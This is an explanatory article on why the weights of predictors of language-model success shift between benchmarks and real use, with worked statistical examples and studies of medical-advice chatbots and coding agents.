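# Why feature weights change between benchmarks and real use of language models

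## Features, weights and five reasons a weight changes

A feature weight is a number in a statistical predictor that sets how much, and in which direction, one measurable property of an input changes the prediction. People who evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots and automated coding tools, fit such predictors because checking every answer by hand is too expensive. They measure features of each response on a benchmark, a set of fixed tasks with known answers or automatic checks, and estimate the weights that best predict success, quality or error. Then they apply the predictor to deployment, where real people use the system for their own purposes and there is no answer key. Often the same features can still be measured, but their weights may differ. A feature that strongly predicted failure on the benchmark may have little predictive value in real use, and sometimes it predicts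 success.

### The predictor and its vocabulary

Take the forecast of whether a coding agent's run succeeded. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands, which it uses in a loop until it declares the task finished. The run is the record of those steps. Let x₁ be 1 if the agent skipped the project's tests and 0 if it ran them, and let x₂ be the number of steps. The simplest predictor is

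score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is a constant, the score of a run with both features at zero. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) starts from this same model and, as is standard, picks the weights that make the recorded successes and failures as probable as possible. With w₁ = −0.7, w₂ = −0.02 and b = 1.5 (invented numbers), a 40-step run with tests scores 0.7, which is a 67% chance of success. The same run without tests scores 0, which is 50%.

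Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, worked with a much longer list. They had a language model read the records of coding-agent runs and mark 24 features. Thirteen of these are kinds of agent misbehaviour, such as skipping tests or looping on an action that has already failed, and most of the rest describe how the user reacted afterwards. For each yes-or-no feature they computed what is here the marginal effect:

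Δ = P(success | feature present) − P(success | feature absent)

Δ is easier to read than a weight, but it doesn't adjust for other features. A weight describes what a feature adds when the other features in the predictor are held fixed. If agents that skip tests also tend to take few steps, the Δ for skipping tests includes part of any effect that short runs have on the success rate.

The source is the data used to fit the weights, and the target is the data they are applied to. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, classifies differences between the two by whether they involve p(x), how common each kind of input is, or p(y | x), how likely each outcome is given the input. Under covariate shift, only p(x) changes. For example, users may bring bigger tasks than those in the benchmark, while runs of any given length succeed as often as before. Under concept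 shift, only p(y | x) changes. For example, runs with the same length and the same testing habits may now succeed at a different rate.

Some covariate shift is hard to avoid with coding agents. Across 143,209 runs, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that observable behaviour changes systematically with the model, the effort setting and the scaffold (the software that wraps the model and gives it tools). Pure cases of either kind of shift are probably rare, and Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, treat real shifts as mixtures of the two.

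Michel also lists label shift, in which the overall success rate changes but the distribution of features within successful runs and within failed runs stays the same. Label shift can change Δ without changing the weight, so the two need separate treatment. Suppose agents skip tests in 20% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones. If 60% of all runs succeed, Δ is −0.33. If only 20% succeed, Δ is −0.19. The logistic weight is −1.39 in both cases, and only the constant b changes. A smaller Δ on harder tasks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the feature should have a smaller weight.

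Evaluators often grade a whole predictor by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two successful runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed runs score 0.6 and 0.2. The success scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards more often than not, and reversing the sign of every weight would turn an AUC of 0.25 into 0.75. Wrong weights can lower the AUC, but a wrong b can't, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

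### Three meanings of "the feature transfers"

The claim that a feature transfers from benchmark to deployment can mean three things. The weakest is that evaluators can still measure the feature. A stronger meaning is that the feature is still informative, so it would improve the forecasts of a predictor that kept the same features but had its weights refitted on labelled deployment data. The strongest is that the feature's weight keeps its sign, so the old weight still moves the forecast in the right direction.

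Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* reports that profiles of agent behaviour remain discriminative across code repositories and programming languages, which is encouraging evidence about measurement. It also reports reproducibly different workflows among agents with nearly the same success rates, so a feature can reliably identify a way of working while carrying almost no information about whether the work succeeded.

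A feature can also remain just as informative when its sign reverses. If test-skipping alone ranks runs with an AUC of 0.65 on the benchmark and 0.35 in deployment, it separates successes from failures equally well in both places. Refitting the weight on deployment data recovers all of that information, whereas keeping the old weight gives worse predictions than dropping the feature.

### A different outcome

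A weight relates a feature to one outcome, and benchmarks and deployment rarely record the same one. On SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, a run succeeds if it passes a set of predefined tests. Deployment has no such check, so evaluators use an outcome proxy, an observable stand-in for success. Wang and colleagues used two. One was whether the project merged (accepted) the pull request, or proposed code change, that the run contributed to. The other was code survival, the fraction of the agent's lines that remain in the merged version. If a run contributed forty lines to a merged pull request and a human replaced twenty of them before the merge, it counts as a full success on the first measure and as 0.5 on the second.

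METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their changes in response to review. This matters for weights too, because a merge after three rounds of feedback is a different outcome from a merge on first submission.

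Changing the outcome being measured can easily reverse the sign of Δ. Suppose spreading an edit over many files raises the chance of passing the tests from 50% to 70%, because the agent catches more of the affected code, but lowers the chance that a maintainer accepts a passing change from 60% to 30%, because the change is tedious to review. If maintainers merge only changes that pass, narrow edits get merged 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% of the time and wide ones 0.70 × 0.30 = 21%. On the same runs, Δ is +0.20 for passing tests and −0.09 for merging, and both values are correct.

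### An unmeasured cause

Now keep the outcome fixed and let something unrecorded affect it. Call this u, and let it be the difficulty of the task on a scale from 0 (trivial) to 1 (hardest). Suppose that success follows

y = α + βx + γu + ε

where x is 1 if the agent skipped the tests, β is the effect of skipping them at a given difficulty, γ is the effect of difficulty, and ε is chance. Difficulty and test-skipping may go together to some degree:

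u = c + δx + v

For a yes-or-no feature, δ is simply the average difficulty of the runs that skipped tests minus the average difficulty of the runs that did not. The remainder v is uncorrelated with x. Substituting the second line into the first gives

y = (α + γc) + (β + γδ)x + (γv + ε)

An evaluator who has no record of difficulty and regresses success on x alone therefore recovers β + γδ. Statisticians call the extra term γδ omitted-variable bias.

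Let β = −0.10, so that skipping tests costs ten percentage points on any given task, and let γ = −0.5. On the benchmark, imagine, the agent skips tests mostly when a hard task has defeated it, and δ = 0.4. The fitted slope is −0.10 + (−0.5)(0.4) = −0.30. In deployment users tell the agent not to bother with tests on trivial changes, so δ = −0.4, and the slope is −0.10 + (−0.5)(−0.4) = +0.10. With α = 0.90 and average difficulties of 0.3 and 0.7, the success rates look like this:

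| | Success rate, tests skipped | Success rate, tests run | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (δ = 0.4) | 45% (difficulty 0.7) | 75% (difficulty 0.3) | −0.30 |
| Deployment (δ = −0.4) | 65% (difficulty 0.3) | 55% (difficulty 0.7) | +0.10 |

The weight has changed sign even though β is the same. The sign changes at δ = −0.2, where the two terms cancel and the feature looks useless. The weight of +0.10 is a correct forecast in deployment, where runs without tests succeed more often. It would be a mistake to treat it as advice to skip tests, because skipping them still lowers the chance of success by ten points on every task.

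The formula is exact for a straight-line fit. Logistic regression behaves in broadly the same way, except that leaving out a strong cause pulls the remaining weights towards zero even when δ is 0.

Something similar happens with run length. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 SWE-bench tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In this comparison the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 263 of the tasks.

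Difficulty explains much of the first result. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, so run length is partly a proxy for difficulty. Difficulty lowers success, so γδ is negative. The within-task comparison does not isolate β either, because it compares different agents. If abler agents also take more steps, then ability is the unmeasured cause, γδ is positive, and longer runs are associated with success for a reason unrelated to their length. Separating the effects of ability and length would require repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, but the dataset has only one run per agent on each task. Mehtiyev and Assunção do show that the sign of the weight on run length depends on which runs the evaluator compares, even within a single benchmark.

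### Noisy labels

Labels in deployment contain mistakes, and Wang and colleagues list several sources: users click a rating by accident or discover a bug after rating, several conversations contribute to one pull request, and users push their own fixes before merging the agent's work. When these mistakes are random, they shrink every effect by a predictable amount.

If a share e of the labels is flipped, regardless of the features and the true outcome, a group of runs with a true success rate of p has a recorded rate of p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p. The difference in recorded rates between runs with the feature and runs without it is then (1 − 2e)Δ, where Δ is the true difference, because the standalone e cancels. A true effect of −0.20 appears as −0.10 when a quarter of the labels are wrong, and it vanishes when half of them are.

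*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) allows the two kinds of mistake to have different rates, μ₁ for true successes recorded as failures and μ₀ for the reverse. The same algebra then gives a measured effect of (1 − μ₀ − μ₁)Δ. If reviewers never review 30% of the good changes and approve 10% of the bad ones, an effect of −0.20 is measured as −0.12. As long as the two rates sum to less than 1, this noise cannot reverse the sign of an effect. It also multiplies the Δ of every feature by the same factor, so if one feature's effect halves in deployment while another's holds steady or reverses, random flips cannot be the whole explanation.

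The key assumption is that labeling mistakes are independent of the features, which is probably too optimistic. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes several alternatives, including Massart noise, where the error rate varies from one example to the next. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that classifiers tolerate random label flips up to a tipping point, but that even small amounts of feature-dependent noise lower accuracy significantly when the noise targets the clearest-cut examples. According to the same paper, real label noise is likely to depend on the features.

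Suppose the agent's true success rate is 50% when it skips tests and 70% when it runs them. Suppose also that reviewers judge tested changes perfectly but merge half of the faulty untested ones, because no failing test warns them. The recorded success rate for untested runs is then 0.50 + 0.25 = 75%, and Δ goes from −0.20 to +0.05. Δ has changed sign rather than only shrinking, because the label now in effect records whether a change got past the reviewer.

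### A feature that never varies

If a feature has the same value in every run in the source, its weight cannot be estimated from those runs. With x₁ = 1 throughout, the predictor reduces to w₂x₂ + (w₁ + b), and any split of the sum between w₁ and b fits equally well, so the estimate of w₁ depends on the fitting software. Many fitting procedures penalise large weights and so return a weight of zero, which a reader can easily mistake for a finding that the feature does not matter.

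The user's reactions are the plainest example. Nine of the 24 features of Wang and colleagues describe the message that follows the agent's work, including whether the user asked for a correction, showed frustration or wanted the changes reverted. In a typical coding benchmark the user speaks only once, at the start, so these features have no values. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), which examined real sessions with GitHub's coding assistant, found that human intervention was positively associated with merging. Autonomous benchmark runs include no human intervention, so they can't supply a weight for it, however many are run.

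A feature can also be constant for one agent and vary across agents. In the data of Mehtiyev and Assunção, the agent built on Claude 3 Opus began editing at step 0 however complex the task was, while another, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, waited until about step 9.5. We can't learn how early editing affects success from either agent's runs alone. Pooling all 19 agents restores the variation, and a later first edit then correlates with a higher success rate, at 0.68. But those 19 agents also differ in many other ways, so a weight estimated from them may reflect a cause that wasn't measured.

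Total constancy is the extreme of something more common. For a straight-line fit, the squared standard error of a weight (its typical sampling error, squared) is approximately

σ² / (n × Var(x) × (1 − R²))

where σ² is the unexplained variance in the outcome, n the number of runs, Var(x) the variance of the feature, and R² the share of that variance which the other features account for. A feature present in half the runs has a variance of 0.25, and one present in 2% has a variance of about 0.02. Other things equal, the rare feature's weight has a standard error some 3.6 times as large.

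A narrow range causes a different problem when the true relation is curved. Suppose success rises with run length up to 50 steps, as agents do more checking, and falls beyond that, as they repeat the same steps. A benchmark whose runs all end before step 50 yields a positive weight, and a deployment full of 200-step runs yields a negative one. The curve is the same in both, so this is covariate shift, and the weight changes because a straight line can't represent the curve.

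### Correlated features and small samples

The remaining terms in the standard-error formula, n and R², can make a weight vary widely without any shift. Suppose skipped tests and thin debugging nearly always occur together. Then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ depends almost entirely on the sum w₁ + w₂, and the pairs (−0.3, 0), (0, −0.3) and (+0.2, −0.5) give nearly the same forecasts. The few runs where the two features differ determine which pair a fit returns. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times what it would be with unrelated features, so a second sample from the same source could easily reverse a sign.

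Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) give an example from outside coding in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*. They predicted how much a model's training on one language helps it with another, using 387 features of grammar and sound, such as whether a language has definite articles. The data covered 24 languages, which form 552 ordered pairs. For each language in turn, they hid the 46 pairs involving it, fitted their predictor on the other 506, and predicted the hidden pairs. In each of these 24 folds, they also ranked the features by importance, measured by how far accuracy on the hidden pairs fell when they scrambled each feature.

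On average, the top-25 lists from two folds shared only three or four features, where chance would give one or two. Their average overlap (features in both lists divided by features in either) was 0.073, against about 0.033 for lists drawn at random. The lists differed this much even though any two folds had 462 of their 506 training pairs in common. The forecasts were still decent, with a correlation of 0.705 between predicted and actual values on hidden pairs.

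Harmsen and colleagues explain this by redundancy. They say hundreds of correlated features encode one coarse signal, and any one of them recovers most of it. A single feature reached 0.622, but they had picked it using data that included the test folds. When they picked the best feature for each fold from its training pairs alone, the figure fell to 0.467, which is still a good part of the signal, but it took about ten features to get back to 0.69.

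The feature ranking came from a linear model, but the 0.705 correlation came from a random forest (an average over many decision trees), so the ranking doesn't show which features mattered to the model that made the good forecasts. Each fold also scored importance on a different hidden language, which adds to the disagreement between folds. When Harmsen and colleagues repeated the tuning of the forest inside each fold, the correlation was 0.58. Even with these caveats, an evaluator who fitted the linear model on one fold and published its ten most important features would have described mostly chance properties of that fold.

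Small samples can also produce spurious relations. The 387 features came from two databases, and the forest did better with the first alone (0.780) than with both (0.705). Shuffling the second database's entries among the languages, which destroys any real information in them, raised the combined figure to 0.751. The forest had evidently been fitting patterns that held among the training languages but failed on the hidden one. Someone who saw only the weights before and after might have called that a shift.

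Unstable weights do little damage while the correlated features stay correlated, because the errors in the weights cancel. If the features become less correlated in deployment, the errors stop cancelling. A predictor with weights (+0.2, −0.5) then gives agents that debug properly a higher score if they skip tests, although nothing in the source data supported this.

### Concept shift and artefacts of estimation

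A different outcome and a changed link to an unmeasured cause are both forms of concept shift. In each case p(y | x) differs between source and target, and more source data would not remove the difference. Predicting merges with weights fitted to passed tests could also be called a new task, since the border between a new task and a shifted one is vague. Michel notes that reversing every label in a yes-or-no task would formally count as a change of distribution, even though the two tasks contradict each other. The distinction makes no practical difference to anyone using the old weights.

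When a cause is unmeasured, whether there is concept shift depends on which features the predictor includes. In the worked example, the chance of success given both test-skipping and difficulty is the same on the benchmark and in real use. Adding difficulty to the predictor therefore turns the concept shift into covariate shift, and the weight on skipping tests becomes −0.10 in both places. Measuring a missing cause can thus remove a difference in weights that would remain if we only collected more data on the original features.

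Label noise is harder to classify. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error, user behaviour and unrecorded confounders as causes of a shift in p(y | x). That is right for measurement error if y is the recorded label, but the relationship between the features and the true outcome hasn't changed. The shrinkage by (1 − 2e) comes from errors in recording the outcomes. An evaluator who wants to predict merges should therefore accept the smaller weight, while one who uses merges as a proxy for good code should try to undo the shrinkage.

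A weight can change because the feature never varied in the source data, or because the estimate differs from sample to sample. Both are problems of estimation, and the underlying relation may be the same in source and target. More runs of the same kind will steady an estimate that differs between samples, but more single-turn benchmark runs can't produce a weight for the user's reactions, because those runs contain none. Sampling error is also the easiest explanation to rule out, by comparing the gap between two weights with its standard error, so it makes sense to test for it before looking for a cause in how people use the system.

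## Medical advice: high scores alone, no gain for the people using the model

How people use a system can also change how useful a benchmark result is. Medical advice is a clear example because one trial tested the same models on the same cases with and without a person in between. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) asked members of the public to work out what was wrong with an imaginary patient and what the patient should do. The study tested whether one number, a model's score on complete case descriptions, forecasts how well people do with that model's help, but it didn't fit a predictor with many features.

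### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and revised them until they agreed on which of five options was best for each, from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key. Every scenario included irrelevant details so that readers had to pick out the relevant ones.

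Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups, each chosen to resemble the national population. Three groups chatted with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked, without knowing which one. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant handled at most two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses. A response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one condition from the doctors' list.

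For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the full text of each scenario 60 times and asked it the same two questions. They added this part after preregistering the design and analysis plan for the human experiment.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
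| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in an average of 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the course of action about as well as the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was. They were worse at identifying conditions, as the control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times theirs (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts the control group under about 48%.

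Participants as a whole chose the right course of action 43% of the time, so even someone who gave the model every detail and copied its answer would have gained only about 13 percentage points on average. Participants could have gained far more in identifying conditions, yet those with a chatbot did worse at this than those without one.

### Where the information went missing

The middle row of the table splits the drop into two steps. When given the full text, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but one came up in only about 69% of chats with participants. At most half of the chats where one did come up led to a correct condition in the participant's final response. The true share is probably lower, since some participants will have thought of the condition themselves.

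Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario, to see how the first loss happened. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. In two chats, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as it received more details. In another, the model focused its reply on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were incidental to the case.

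Two GPT-4o users were given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar. However, only the second user said the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. That detail may partly explain the different advice, but two chats aren't enough to tell, because the model might have given different replies even to identical messages. Whatever the reason for the difference, advice to rest at home was dangerous for either user.

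The second loss happened when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final responses, and 38.7% of those were on the list, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random.

A much smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), found something similar. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. When physicians found a ChatGPT answer more accurate and complete, laypeople tended to find it harder to understand, but they tended to trust Gemini's answers more when they were more medically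 accurate. Ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 are too few to generalise from, but it's plausible that people without medical training have trouble telling a good suggestion from a bad one.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They compared each model's accuracy on the 236 questions that mentioned conditions from their scenarios with its users' accuracy on the scenarios themselves. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

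Exam accuracy was largely uncorrelated with users' success from one scenario to the next, so it deserves almost no weight in predicting which scenarios will go badly. This is a more serious problem than a constant gap between the two, which we could subtract from every forecast. Sampling noise may explain some of the weak correlation, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage. With six questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 16 percentage points.

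The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o. The model received a scenario and instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, consult another model and then answer the same two questions. The researchers ran this ten times for each combination of scenario and model, 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients did better than real people, answering correctly 60.7% of the time on conditions and 57.3% on the course of action.

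Simulated patients and real users also succeeded and failed on different scenarios. For the course of action, the slope of real accuracy on simulated accuracy was 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. Each slope is the weight in a predictor with a single feature. A weight of 0.33 means that if simulated patients always get one scenario right and always get another wrong, we should expect real users' accuracy on the two to differ by only 33 percentage points. For conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. Each regression had only ten scenarios, and the margins of error on these last three slopes run from 0.29 to 0.51, so a modest positive relation remains possible. A faithful simulation would give a slope of 1, which is well outside these margins.

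### What complete case descriptions hold constant

When a benchmark supplies the whole case description, the model always receives 100% of the relevant facts. This is an extreme case of restricted range, and because the share of facts never varies, the benchmark can't be used to estimate a weight for it. Among real users the share varies a great deal, and a model that does well with complete information may do badly when the user doesn't mention where the pain is.

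Simulated patients loosen the restriction only slightly. They can leave out information, but all of them were the same model with the full scenario in its prompt. Their choices varied far less than those of real people. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

Restricted range can explain only the first loss. The second arises because the outcome changes from what the model answers to what the person concludes. The evidence for restricted range is also indirect, because Bean and colleagues recorded how complete the messages were in 30 of 1,800 chats and did not estimate how much completeness raised the chance of success.

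A benchmark can deliberately restore some of the variation. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUT-Bench, which tests models on tasks that need software tools, such as booking a room. It has 234 tasks, each in seven versions. In one version the user is clear and cooperative. In the other six the user leaves out essential details, buries the request in irrelevant ones, invents details, changes goals, makes contradictory demands or is impatient and hostile. The task stays the same across versions, so a change in the success rate beyond chance comes from the user's messages.

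Missing details lowered the success rate the most. The average for five leading proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 42.9% with the cooperative user to 23.5% with the user who left out details. It fell only to 38.1% with the impatient user and 39.3% with the user who changed goals. Users also seem to leave out details often. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, it put 22.6% of them in one of the six difficult categories, most often missing details.

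These users are artificial too, since a language model wrote their messages, and Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation. Small counts can also make percentage changes misleading. When the user makes contradictory demands, Llama 3.1 8B succeeds at four tasks instead of three, which raises its success rate from 1.28% to 1.71%, a relative improvement of 33.6%.

### Does the gap persist with newer models?

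Most later studies on this leave out the lay user. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone on ten written scenarios, and both recognised all five emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also uses written cases, but varies how complete they are. Each of its 30 scenarios has one version with only symptoms and history and another that adds findings such as laboratory values.

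Models do less well with simulated patients. In *MedPI* (2026), GPT-5 scored above other models on core medical competence but well below what the researchers think safe deployment would require. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and physicians questioned the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The models reached the correct diagnosis in 26.7% of cases on average, while the physicians reached it in 48.3% and used about 40% fewer turns. The model that asked least stopped after five turns and got 25% right. Models newer than those of 2024 clearly still have difficulty getting the right information from a patient, at least a simulated one.

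*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the largest study with real illness. It recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned them to five versions of a symptom-checking system built on Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. The other four were designed to draw out more information, either by asking the standard questions that doctors learn or by questioning the user for a minimum number of turns. The system was counted as accurate if one of its top five suggestions matched the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, and each of the four was more accurate than it. Accuracy did not differ clearly between standard questions (77.5%) and questions that the model chose itself (72.1%).

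This fits the account of the first loss well and suggests that better interviewing can repair much of it. It isn't evidence about the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the system's list of suggestions rather than what the participants concluded or did, and they had no group without AI. The system did better than doctors in their comparison, but the doctors only read the finished transcripts and couldn't ask questions.

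Asking questions is another feature whose weight may well reverse. It improved accuracy in the symptom study. In RUT-Bench, however, Yang and colleagues count it as a failure when a model stops and waits for the user to clarify, because they designed the tasks so that the missing details could be inferred. A predictor fitted to RUT-Bench could therefore penalise a model for asking questions that help a patient with stomach pain.

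Some people do benefit from a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of suggestions, so they are likely to avoid both losses that lay users suffered. Another randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, involved real patients, but its main outcomes were consultation length, coordination of care and ease of communication.

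None of these studies repeats the most important comparison, between the decisions laypeople make with a newer model and those they make with their usual sources. In the newer results, models still perform differently when given complete descriptions than in conversations. This evidence doesn't establish whether the public now benefits from the models' help.

### Objections to the trial

One objection is that the participants weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms, while a person with a real headache can notice things that a written scenario doesn't mention and has more reason to try hard. Bean and colleagues reply that written scenarios avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests once models succeed in this setting. Real illness also brings stress, so real patients might do better or worse than these participants. The Google study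 weakens the objection, since its participants had real symptoms and the user-led conversations still did worst.

Another fair criticism is that the study tested older models. Bean and colleagues accept that their results are a lower bound and say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores would help real users. But the models already identified conditions well on their own, so more medical knowledge would have done little to help the people using them do the same. To close that gap, newer models would have to be better at asking questions and explaining their answers.

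The control group had search engines and the NHS website, so the trial shows that telling people to use a chatbot was no improvement on what they already did. That is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to recommend one, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is useless to someone with nothing else to consult. The comparison may also change over time, because AI summaries in search results were still uncommon when the trial ran in late 2024, and a control group today would probably see many more of them.

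### The review of 28 deployment cases

The trial may be one instance of a general rule. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue from 28 cases in education, healthcare, software engineering and law that the gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness is "systematic, cross-domain, and recurring rather than anecdotal".

Their selection of cases can't support this. They describe no search procedure and no criteria for including or excluding a case. According to the caption of their table, every system in it scored well on a benchmark and then failed at what mattered in deployment. If cases were included because they failed, we can't use the table to estimate how often systems fail, since it would look the same whether the 28 failures came from 30 deployments or 30,000.

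The collection is also uneven. Mondal and Bhardwaj count 28 cases in the abstract, 25 later in the text and 24 in the caption. Several of the systems are not language models, including a sepsis alarm, a tool for scoring tenants and a score that predicts reoffending. Some entries describe a worry rather than an observed failure, such as the suggestion that AI summaries "plausibly degrade" long-term memory.

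The cases can show that particular kinds of failure happen. One algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, so weights that suited predicting cost were wrong for predicting need. Classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned to rely on the scanner, the hospital and the patient's position, and they failed on data where those clues were no longer correlated with the disease. To learn how common such failures are, someone would have to list deployments before knowing how they turned out.

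## Coding agents: a success predictor trained on benchmarks and tried on real work

Coding agents allow a closer look at feature weights than the medical trial did, because one team has measured the same list of features on benchmark runs and on real work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) documents that real work in almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The sessions come from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed a tool that logs each session and links it to the resulting commits (changes saved to the project's history).

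### What users do in real sessions

The developers in SWE-chat wrote about 13 prompts per session, compared with one in a typical coding benchmark. In sessions with Claude Code, they interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of prompts, for instance by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that the result was broken. The agent stopped to ask them a question in only about 3% of turns. Developers asked the agent to write new code in 12.1% of prompts and to explain existing code in 18.2%.

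Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit, and users deleted another 29.8%. In a quarter of sessions, the user wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as debugging.

These habits may change quickly. In the first release of the data, from April 2026, only 44.3% of agent-written lines reached a commit. By September the number of repositories had grown from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%. The agents may have improved, or the new users may differ from the old ones. Either way, weights fitted to April's sessions could be out of date by September, even though no benchmark is involved. The sample is also unusual, since everyone in it chose to publish their sessions and about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

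### Segments, features and outcomes

Wang and colleagues, whose 24 features were an earlier example, studied 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. A long conversation rarely succeeds or fails as a whole, so they cut each one into segments. A segment begins with a user's message and ends when the agent signals that it has finished. If a user asks for a date filter, then for a fix to its time zones, and then for a commit, those are three segments. This gave 151,837 segments, about four per conversation, whereas a benchmark task normally has one.

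OpenAI's o3 model marked the features in every segment. The features cover agent misbehaviour, the user's reactions and infrastructure faults, such as a network failure. The model's input included the user's next message, if there was one, but not what later happened to the code.

The benchmark runs came from SWE-bench and from SWE-Gym, a similar collection that is often used for training and also relies on unit tests. For real segments, Wang and colleagues used the two outcome proxies introduced earlier. The merge label is simple, but every segment that contributed to a pull request gets the same one, even if later segments overwrote its work. Code survival gives each segment its own value:

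survival(s) = Σ lines_in_final(c) / Σ lines_total(c)

Both sums run over the commits c from segment s and count added and modified lines. If a segment produced commits of 30 and 10 lines, and the merged version keeps 27 and 3 of them, survival is (27 + 3)/(30 + 10) = 0.75. Lines are matched by file path and text, so renaming a file before the merge would apparently reduce survival to zero even if every line stayed in use.

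Survival also doesn't account for code the agent should have written but didn't. If an agent builds half a feature and the user writes the other half, all the agent's lines may survive, which gives the segment a score of 1.

Baumann and colleagues also report a code survival rate, 65.4%, but they divide by all the lines the agent had left in the files, whether or not anyone committed them. Code that a user discards before committing lowers their rate but never enters the formula above, so the two measures aren't comparable.

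Most segments have no outcome label. Only 4% have a survival label, because the researchers could not confidently trace a commit to the others, and only 6% have a merge label.

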